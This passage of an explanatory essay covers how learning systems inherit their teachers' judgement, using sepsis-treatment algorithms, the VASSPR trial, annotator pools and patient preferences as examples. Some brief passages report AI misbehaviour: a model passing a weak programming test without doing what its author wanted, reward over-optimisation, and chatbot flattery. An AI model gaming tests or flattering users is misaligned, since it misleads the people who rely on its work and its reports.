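weight = product, over all decisions, of (probability of the recorded action under the new policy / its probability under the doctors).

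Suppose doctors start a drug early for one patient in five, and the new policy always starts it early. Each patient who started early then has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, because they count for themselves and four similar patients who started late. Patients who started late have a weight of 0. The weighted version of the method, which OVISS used, multiplies each patient's result by their weight, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the weights.

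When there are many decisions, the weights make the estimate depend on a handful of patients. If doctors agree with a policy 95% of the time, and each agreement is independent, 29% of patients will match it for a whole day of hourly decisions, but only 0.2% will match it for five days. Among the 2,362 OVISS patients for whom both the doctors and the rule started vasopressin, only 14% got it in the hour the rule chose. The rule's estimated reward was 31 points above the doctors' across the validation data (interval 15 to 52). In the 628 California patients held back for testing, the gain was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). The mortality figure of 0.81 comes from a different method, which compares care with the rule hour by hour, so a patient whose treatment matched the rule for part of the stay still contributes.

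A larger sample makes these estimates more precise but doesn't remove confounding. Suppose starting vasopressin early makes no difference, but well-staffed wards start it early more often and lose fewer patients for other reasons.

| | Started early | Of whom died | Started late | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed ward | 60 | 18 | 40 | 12 |
| Short-staffed ward | 20 | 8 | 80 | 32 |
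| Both | 80 | 26 (32.5%) | 120 | 44 (36.7%) |

Within each ward, the timing makes no difference to the death rate. But if the records leave out staffing, early treatment appears to lower the odds of death, with an odds ratio of 0.83, close to the OVISS figure. If the records include staffing, each early starter gets a weight of 1/0.6 on the well-staffed ward and 1/0.2 on the short-staffed ward. The estimated death rate under early treatment is then 35%, the same as the actual rate for all 200 patients.

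Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for many measurements, but they acknowledge that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention from staff. They also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio R above 1,

E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio roughly approximates the risk ratio, so 0.81 becomes 0.90. The inverse of 0.90 is 1.11, which gives E = 1.46. A hidden factor could therefore explain the result if it were associated with both treatment and death by a ratio of about 1.46 each. If one association is stronger, the other can be weaker. In the ward example, early starters are 2.25 times as likely as late starters to be on the well-staffed ward, but the death rate on the short-staffed ward is only 1.33 times the rate on the well-staffed one.

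They also ran two checks that should have found no effect if the method was sound. The first tested whether following the rule predicted dying in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and it didn't. But better nursing would reduce deaths in both, so this check could not have detected the kind of confounding in the ward example. The second tested an arbitrary rule, to start vasopressin two hours after shock began. Patients whose care matched this rule did not have lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). This is more reassuring, since attentive staff might also be more likely to act at two hours.

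The result also depended on choices in the program's design. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an event five days away 30% of its full weight, while a factor of 0.95 gives it 0.2%. With 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and was no longer statistically significant. The link with mortality also lost significance when the researchers gave every part of the reward equal weight or grouped the data into two-hour steps.

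Hospital staff take readings and change treatments at irregular times, but researchers usually divide the records into equal intervals. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that programs trained on such records adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular times. The usual tests on past records miss this problem because researchers divide the test data into the same intervals, so a program could pass them all and still be unsafe on a ward.

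Another study of hospital records gives a further reason for doubt. Doctors at one hospital were supposed to withhold vasopressin until norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min, then start it. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) found that 30.6% of patients died when doctors followed this rule and 52.6% when they didn't. After adjustment, the odds of death were still more than twice as high when doctors departed from it. Doctors following this rule would often wait when OVISS would recommend starting vasopressin, yet following either one was associated with fewer deaths. This may be because patients whose treatment fits a protocol tend to be easier to treat. The study covered only 155 patients, and de Nadal cautions that it cannot establish cause.

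*Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on adjustment. Its main data came from one of the databases used to validate OVISS. Of the patients who got vasopressin in the first three hours of shock, 53.8% died in hospital, compared with 38.1% of those who got only norepinephrine. After the researchers adjusted for 24 measurements, the difference in deaths within 14 days was 1.6 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no difference. The researchers regard this comparison as especially open to confounding, because doctors add vasopressin when patients are getting worse.

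### A randomised trial of earlier treatment

While researchers were debating OVISS, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho were already directly testing when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the trial, VASSPR, which compared two thresholds. In some months, a hospital's standard orders were for nurses to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. In the other months, the threshold was 0.4. Each hospital began with a randomly assigned threshold and switched to the other every month.

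This design addresses the staffing problem because a well-staffed ward uses each threshold about half the time. The threshold depends only on the hospital and the month, so a patient's condition cannot influence it either.

The trial enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025, and its results came out in October 2026. The groups did not differ significantly in deaths over 28 days, time out of hospital or other measures of recovery, according to Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026). The early group had slightly more cases of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no improvement in deaths or other outcomes.

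The trial was large enough for this to be informative. Peltan and colleagues had planned for 2,050 patients, which would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 27.6%. The trial had nearly twice as many, so it could detect a difference of roughly 4 percentage points. Suppose that earlier treatment had an odds ratio for death of 0.81 among patients sick enough to reach the lower threshold. On the planners' assumptions, about 70% of patients would reach it, and 40% of those would die if treated under the higher threshold. Deaths in the whole group would then fall by about 3.5 points, which the trial had a good chance of detecting, though it could easily have missed a benefit of one point.

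Earlier trials had followed a similar pattern. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* reviewed studies of starting any vasopressor before patients have received all their fluids. Two large randomised trials found no improvement in survival. Studies of past records had conflicting results, mainly because of confounding and differing definitions.

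### Does the trial refute the OVISS rule?

VASSPR tested two fixed thresholds for starting vasopressin, but OVISS recommends a different starting point for each patient, based mainly on time since shock began, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate. Of the patients it would treat, a quarter would start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.08 µg/kg/min or less, below the trial's lower threshold, and another quarter would start at 0.45 or more, above the higher one.

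A rule like this could help even if earlier treatment doesn't help on average. Suppose that starting early saves 3 in every 100 patients in one half of a population and kills 3 in every 100 in the other half. A trial of early treatment for everyone would find no difference in deaths. A rule that could tell the two halves apart would save 1.5 more patients in every 100 than treating everyone late. In the OVISS researchers' own data, three simple rules, such as starting whenever lactate exceeds 4, were associated with worse survival than ordinary care. The researchers might therefore have predicted that a fixed threshold would do poorly.

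However, a rule that gives vasopressin to 87% of patients is not very selective about who gets it, so most of its benefit would have to come from choosing the right hour. The trial also makes it much less likely that the OVISS result arose because most patients do better with earlier vasopressin. The remaining explanations are skilful timing and confounding. Confounding looks more likely, because vasopressin has had little effect on deaths in randomised trials, but only a trial of the rule itself can settle the question. Hospitals could show doctors the rule's advice in some months and hide it in others. According to Europa Press, the VASSPR hospitals are already using that trial's infrastructure to run further trials in routine care.

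The difference in care between the two groups was also limited, because doctors in VASSPR were free to ignore the threshold and about three in ten patients were expected never to need even 0.1 µg/kg/min. The trial therefore measured the effect of adopting a guideline, which is what a hospital manager needs to know, but it may understate the effect of the drug on a patient who gets it early.

### What could play the trial's part for a chatbot?

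For some tasks, a computer can check an answer without human judgement. It can run a program on test cases, compare a sum with the known result or check each step of a formal proof. Developers use such checks as rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained one version of its model R1 this way, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek chose fixed checks over a learned reward model partly to avoid reward over-optimisation.

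These rewards let a model surpass its teachers because they don't depend on the teachers' judgement. A proof that no mathematician expected still earns the reward if the checker accepts it. But somebody has to write the test, and a model can pass a poor one without doing what its author wanted, as in Wen and colleagues' programming tasks. A proof checker is stricter, but it doesn't check whether the statement it verified is the one the user meant.

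Advice to people is harder to check, but developers can run something close to a clinical trial, much like Cheng and colleagues' experiment on flattery. A developer could randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot and find out months later whether they had paid off their debts or kept up their treatment. This takes much longer than collecting ratings, and the result may be out of date if the company has since replaced both versions. Measuring only clicks or satisfaction would be quicker, but these are the kind of proxy that misled OpenAI in 2025.

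Such an experiment also requires agreement on which results are good. This was easy in VASSPR because nearly everyone prefers survival. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her elderly father into a care home against his wishes. Researchers could follow a thousand such families and record falls, costs and regrets. They could use this data to improve the advice, but not to determine how much added safety would justify a loss of independence. Asking the daughter later whether she is satisfied doesn't solve the problem either, because the chatbot may have changed what she cares about.

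Developers also cannot assume that skill on checkable problems carries over to these questions. In Ni and colleagues' tests on the most disputed items, reasoning models usually did worse than chat models.

### How far should a learner depart from its teachers?

Unusual advice is usually wrong, even when it has passed a test on past data. Suppose that one in 20 of the changes a program proposes is an improvement, and that off-policy evaluation approves 80% of the improvements and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, it will approve 40 improvements and 190 others, so an approved change has only a 17% chance of being an improvement. If a randomised trial then detects 80% of the improvements and wrongly finds a benefit in 2.5% of the others, a change that passes both tests has an 87% chance of being an improvement. These figures are invented, but they show why a hospital should not act on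 off-policy evaluation alone. They also overstate the chance that an approved change is an improvement, because the program searches for whatever looks best in the data and so tends to pick changes that the evaluation overrates.

Ordinary practice has the advantage that doctors know roughly how often their usual treatment goes wrong and what to do when it does. The case for caution is even stronger on questions of value. If a chatbot departs from what nearly all its teachers think about honesty or consent, its developers may have no way to tell whether it has discovered something about morality or its training went wrong.

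One reason for a system to depart from its teachers' judgement is that the mistakes they share go on harming patients until somebody tries something else. Staying close to their judgement also doesn't settle what to do when they disagree. Both thresholds in VASSPR were within normal practice, so a system told to do what doctors do could have justified using either.

Learners have also found things that their teachers would have rejected. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong Go players, then improved by playing against itself with winning as its only reward. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made a move that its model of human play gave a probability of about one in 10,000. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. A strong enough penalty for departing from human play would have ruled out the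 move.

Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so AlphaGo could test strange moves in millions of games without hurting anyone. It seems right to decide how much freedom to give a learner by how clearly and safely its ideas can be tested. A model that writes proofs can try anything, because a checker will catch its mistakes within minutes. A sepsis program should stay within the range of what competent doctors already do until a trial supports going further. On questions of value that no test can settle, a chatbot can still raise an argument its teachers overlooked, but it should leave the decision to people.

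Researchers can also use disagreements between a program and its teachers to decide what to test next. If the OVISS rule and a patient's doctor choose different hours for vasopressin, and other doctors would consider either choice reasonable, a hospital could ask for permission to choose between them at random. Each such patient would add evidence about the decisions on which the rule and the doctors differ.

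## Whose interests does the teacher speak for?

A doctor chooses treatment for a patient, and an annotator rates answers that other people will read. A learner could therefore infer its teacher's goals exactly and still miss what the patient or user wanted.

Suppose a course of chemotherapy adds six months of life on average but causes four months of severe side effects. The doctor thinks a month of side effects cancels out one extra month of life, so the treatment has a net benefit of two months. The patient thinks it cancels out two, which makes the treatment a net loss of two months. A program that inferred the doctor's weights perfectly would recommend the chemotherapy. More records or a better model of doctors' mistakes would not help, because choosing the treatment is correct by the doctor's own standard.

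### Misdiagnosing what a patient wants

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients’ Preferences Matter*, call this kind of error a preference misdiagnosis. They argue that the right treatment depends on two diagnoses: which illness the patient has, and what the patient would choose if fully informed. They describe Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer, whose surgeon insists on removing the breast. The operation succeeds. Later, Susan learns that a friend of the same age turned down surgery and took hormone therapy to slow her cancer, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realises she would have done the same, but never mentions it again. Her file would show a correct diagnosis and a successful operation, so a learner would take it as an example of good care.

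In one study that Mulley and colleagues cite, doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also thought that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but only 59% of those patients did.

Patients' own choices can also change once they know more. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), a shorter article based on the same report, describes a British randomised trial in women with abnormal menstrual bleeding. When researchers gave women a guide to the options and interviewed them about their priorities, the share who had surgery fell from 48% to 38%. (Mulley earns royalties from guides of this kind.)

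A learner can't correct for preference misdiagnosis by shifting every decision in the same direction. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, a systematic review, found that patients generally cared more than physicians about the health benefit and accepted more risk of side effects. But some doctors judge their patients well. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, physicians' estimates of what patients wanted closely matched the choices patients had made in an earlier study. That comparison was between two groups' averages, though, and a doctor who knows that 59% of patients put long life first may still not know whether the next patient does.

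### When the patient cannot answer

The ventilator and sepsis programs learned from intensive care, where patients can seldom speak for themselves. Most deaths there follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and *I Wish I Knew* notes that very few patients can take part in that decision. A relative usually acts as the patient's surrogate. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) explains that in many countries surrogates must choose what the patient would have chosen, rather than what they themselves prefer or think best. This standard is called substituted judgment.

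*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a long coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Several studies found that physicians were even less accurate.

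This limits what a learner can gain by studying surrogates. Suppose a program predicts a surrogate's yes-or-no decision correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the surrogate's. It would then match the patient's wishes in 64% of cases (0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.1). Predicting the surrogate perfectly would raise that only to 68%.

Even the 68% figure may overstate surrogates' accuracy, because some choices are easy to guess. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. They agreed 96% of the time about a clot-dissolving drug, but nearly everybody wanted it, so chance alone would have produced 95% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. It was −0.02 for the decision to join one type of clinical trial, so surrogates did no better than guessing.

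Surrogates have wishes of their own. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Relatives may also have different priorities from the patient. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 88% of patients and 65% of family members chose independence in daily life as a priority, while 37% of patients and 52% of family members chose living longer.

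The evidence is mixed on whether talking with patients beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues report that it did not, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences did considerably better.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. A rule like this will always be wrong about the minority who would want treatment even in a permanent coma.

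Some researchers therefore propose fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own messages and other digital traces to predict what the patient would want. Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if those traces reveal what the patient wanted, people can just read them, and if they don't, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what similar people want. The first half of this argument seems weaker, because a model could help a family find the one relevant message among thousands. It should then show them the message so they can judge it for themselves.

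The hospital records that IRL learns from may be even further from patients' wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time.

### Learning from patients' pain

One way around the problem is to take the training label from the patient. In 2021, a team that included two of the researchers who had exposed racial bias in predictions of health spending did this for knee arthritis. Black patients in their American data reported worse pain than other patients, even when radiologists gave their X-rays the same grade. The extra pain came either from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside it that the grades did not capture. Doctors had developed the grading system decades earlier in white British populations.

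The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, then tested it on 1,295 other patients. The average gap in pain scores between Black and other patients was 10.6 points, and the standard deviation of the scores was 16.2.

| Comparing patients with the same | Remaining gap in pain | Share of the gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
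| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's only input was the X-ray, so stress could not affect its score unless it left some trace in the image. The network also predicted pain within racial groups, which suggests that it was not just detecting race. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to come from features of the knee that the standard grade leaves out, and that more radiologists using the same scale would not have found.

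The choice of patients who supplied the labels also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did, while networks trained on diverse groups of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average.

If surgeons used the network's score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The study couldn't test whether those operations would help, or identify the features the network was using. The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Patients are the best source on how much a knee hurts, but they may not know which treatment would relieve the pain, so a learner that recommends treatment needs medical evidence too.

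### Mixing patients' and doctors' views

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, tried to let a program learn how much weight to give each side. They simulated 10,000 cases, each with a true outcome, such as whether a patient takes a medicine as prescribed. A language model produced two descriptions of each case, one from the community's point of view and one from a physician's, and turned each into a list of numbers. A small network scores both, and the program combines the scores:

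combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score.

The program learns α from simulated feedback. The community judges every case, but some of its answers are flipped at random. Physicians judge only a sample of cases and lean towards saying the patient will take the medicine. The program earns reward when its prediction matches either group's judgment, and α also sets how much each match counts.

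α fell, giving physicians more weight, as Templin and colleagues made the community's answers noisier, and rose as they made physicians more biased. When both sources were poor, α settled near 0.5. When only one was poor, it tended towards 0 or 1, although values between about 0.4 and 0.6 predicted the true outcome best. In an example where neither group made errors, α still rose close to 1, leaving physicians with almost no influence.

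The reward may explain why α goes to extremes. Suppose the program agrees with physicians 95% of the time and with the community 80% of the time. The reward is then 0.80α + 0.95(1 − α), which is highest when α is 0. A group therefore loses influence when the program agrees with it less often. In a real community, people who want different things could look like noisy raters and lose influence too.

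No patients or physicians took part in the simulation. Both groups' answers are altered copies of the same true outcome, so every disagreement between them is an error. Templin and colleagues also cite a real disagreement, from a study of cholesterol drugs. Patients ranked how they take the drug and how often as the second and third most important of six features, while providers ranked these two last. Neither side is wrong here, and there is no true outcome to score them against. Templin and colleagues propose trying the method with real patients and clinicians, perhaps in a randomised trial that tracks symptoms and the burden of treatment.

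### Whom do annotators represent?

A doctor at least has a particular patient to ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes several groups of people who stood between the model and its eventual users:

- About 40 contractors chose between answers. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.
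- OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases.
- Customers supplied the requests. Their aims could conflict with those of the people using their products, for example if a company wanted to keep users on its platform for as long as possible.

The contractors could not see the context in which anyone would read an answer, and for most comparisons OpenAI paid only one contractor to choose. The paper says that the contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect, and does not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

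*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements come from very few annotators, sometimes the developer's own staff. Outsiders can seldom check whom the annotators represent, because public datasets rarely include detailed information about them, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026).

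*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a broader effort, the Community Alignment dataset, with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Developers often ask annotators to follow a set of rules, which makes them speak for whoever wrote the rules. These annotators were told to rely solely on their own opinions, so each speaks only for people who share those opinions, and all of them came from a single data-labelling platform.

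OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. The participants ranked answers to sensitive requests, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, but less often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. All the participants could read English, and OpenAI says the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The company adopted some of the changes the results suggested and rejected or postponed others.

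The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good answer. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used these criteria to score new answers. An individual preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. As with the HIV physicians, it is easier to know what a group wants on average than what one person wants.

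### What keeps each teacher honest?

| | Clinician | Annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Years of study and supervised practice | Often a screening test and written guidelines |
| Permission to work | A licence that a regulator can withdraw | A contract that the developer can end |
| Main duty | To the patient, by law | To the developer's instructions |
| Consent | Patients can usually refuse treatment | Users seldom have a say in the ratings |
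| Checks on quality | Colleagues, complaints and lawsuits | Agreement with researchers or other annotators |

Hospital records give some evidence of what patients want, because a patient who strongly objected to a treatment could have refused consent. But the patient may have consented based on false information. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* cites an American study of patients having a planned procedure to widen the arteries of the heart. Nearly 90% believed it would reduce their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it would not.

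Medicine's other safeguards are also weak here. Mulley and colleagues say that doctors receive little if any training in working out what patients want, and rarely face serious consequences for getting it wrong. A hospital that removes a healthy breast by mistake will investigate, but Susan's hospital has no reason to because nobody knows that anything went wrong.

Annotators' pay can depend on following the guidelines, so a conscientious annotator may give high ratings to answers that users dislike. Comparing annotators' ratings with those of the developer's researchers will catch people who ignore the guidelines, but it won't reveal that the guidelines serve users badly. Mulley and colleagues want health services to measure how often doctors misjudge patients' preferences. Developers could similarly take a sample of requests, ask the users who sent them to judge the answers, and compare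 their choices with the annotators'.

### Treatment goals and moral questions

Most patients and doctors want treatment to prolong life, relieve pain or restore lost abilities. People bring a much wider range of aims to a general chatbot. The requests in *CoVal* include questions about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, what economic advantages polygyny has in rural Senegal, and how a manager can legally avoid hiring women. For the question about Senegal, one criterion was to include relevant Islamic context, while another was to leave out religious commentary unless the user requested it. Hitzig and colleagues produced a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each request, but warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

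Preference data may contain few examples of such questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined conversations from three datasets. Those from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, were mostly about facts, while Community Alignment had a larger share about morals and personal relationships. A reward model trained mainly on factual questions has to extrapolate from them to predict people's preferences on moral ones.

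People disagree about the goals of medicine too. The review of very old intensive-care patients cites a survey in which most seriously ill people said they would refuse treatment if they would survive with severe mental or physical impairment. In another study, most said that needing a breathing tube to live would be as bad as death or worse. Giving a sepsis program its largest reward for survival puts length of life ahead of quality of life. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that often no option is medically best, so the choice depends on how the patient weighs the risks and benefits. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers also had different ideas of good care.

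But doctors can often settle such questions one patient at a time. If one woman wants every possible treatment and another wants only comfort, both can have what they want without having to agree. A chatbot can likewise give one user a short answer and another a long one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* extends this deference to harder questions by having models follow instructions from the company, developers and users. The company says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models instead used its view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey.

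Deferring to the user works less well when an answer affects other people. A manager who wants to avoid hiring women may be delighted with a legal trick for doing so, but the women who apply have no say in the conversation. Doctors face a similar conflict when two patients need the last intensive-care bed. Even if they know exactly what each patient wants, they still have to decide who should get it.
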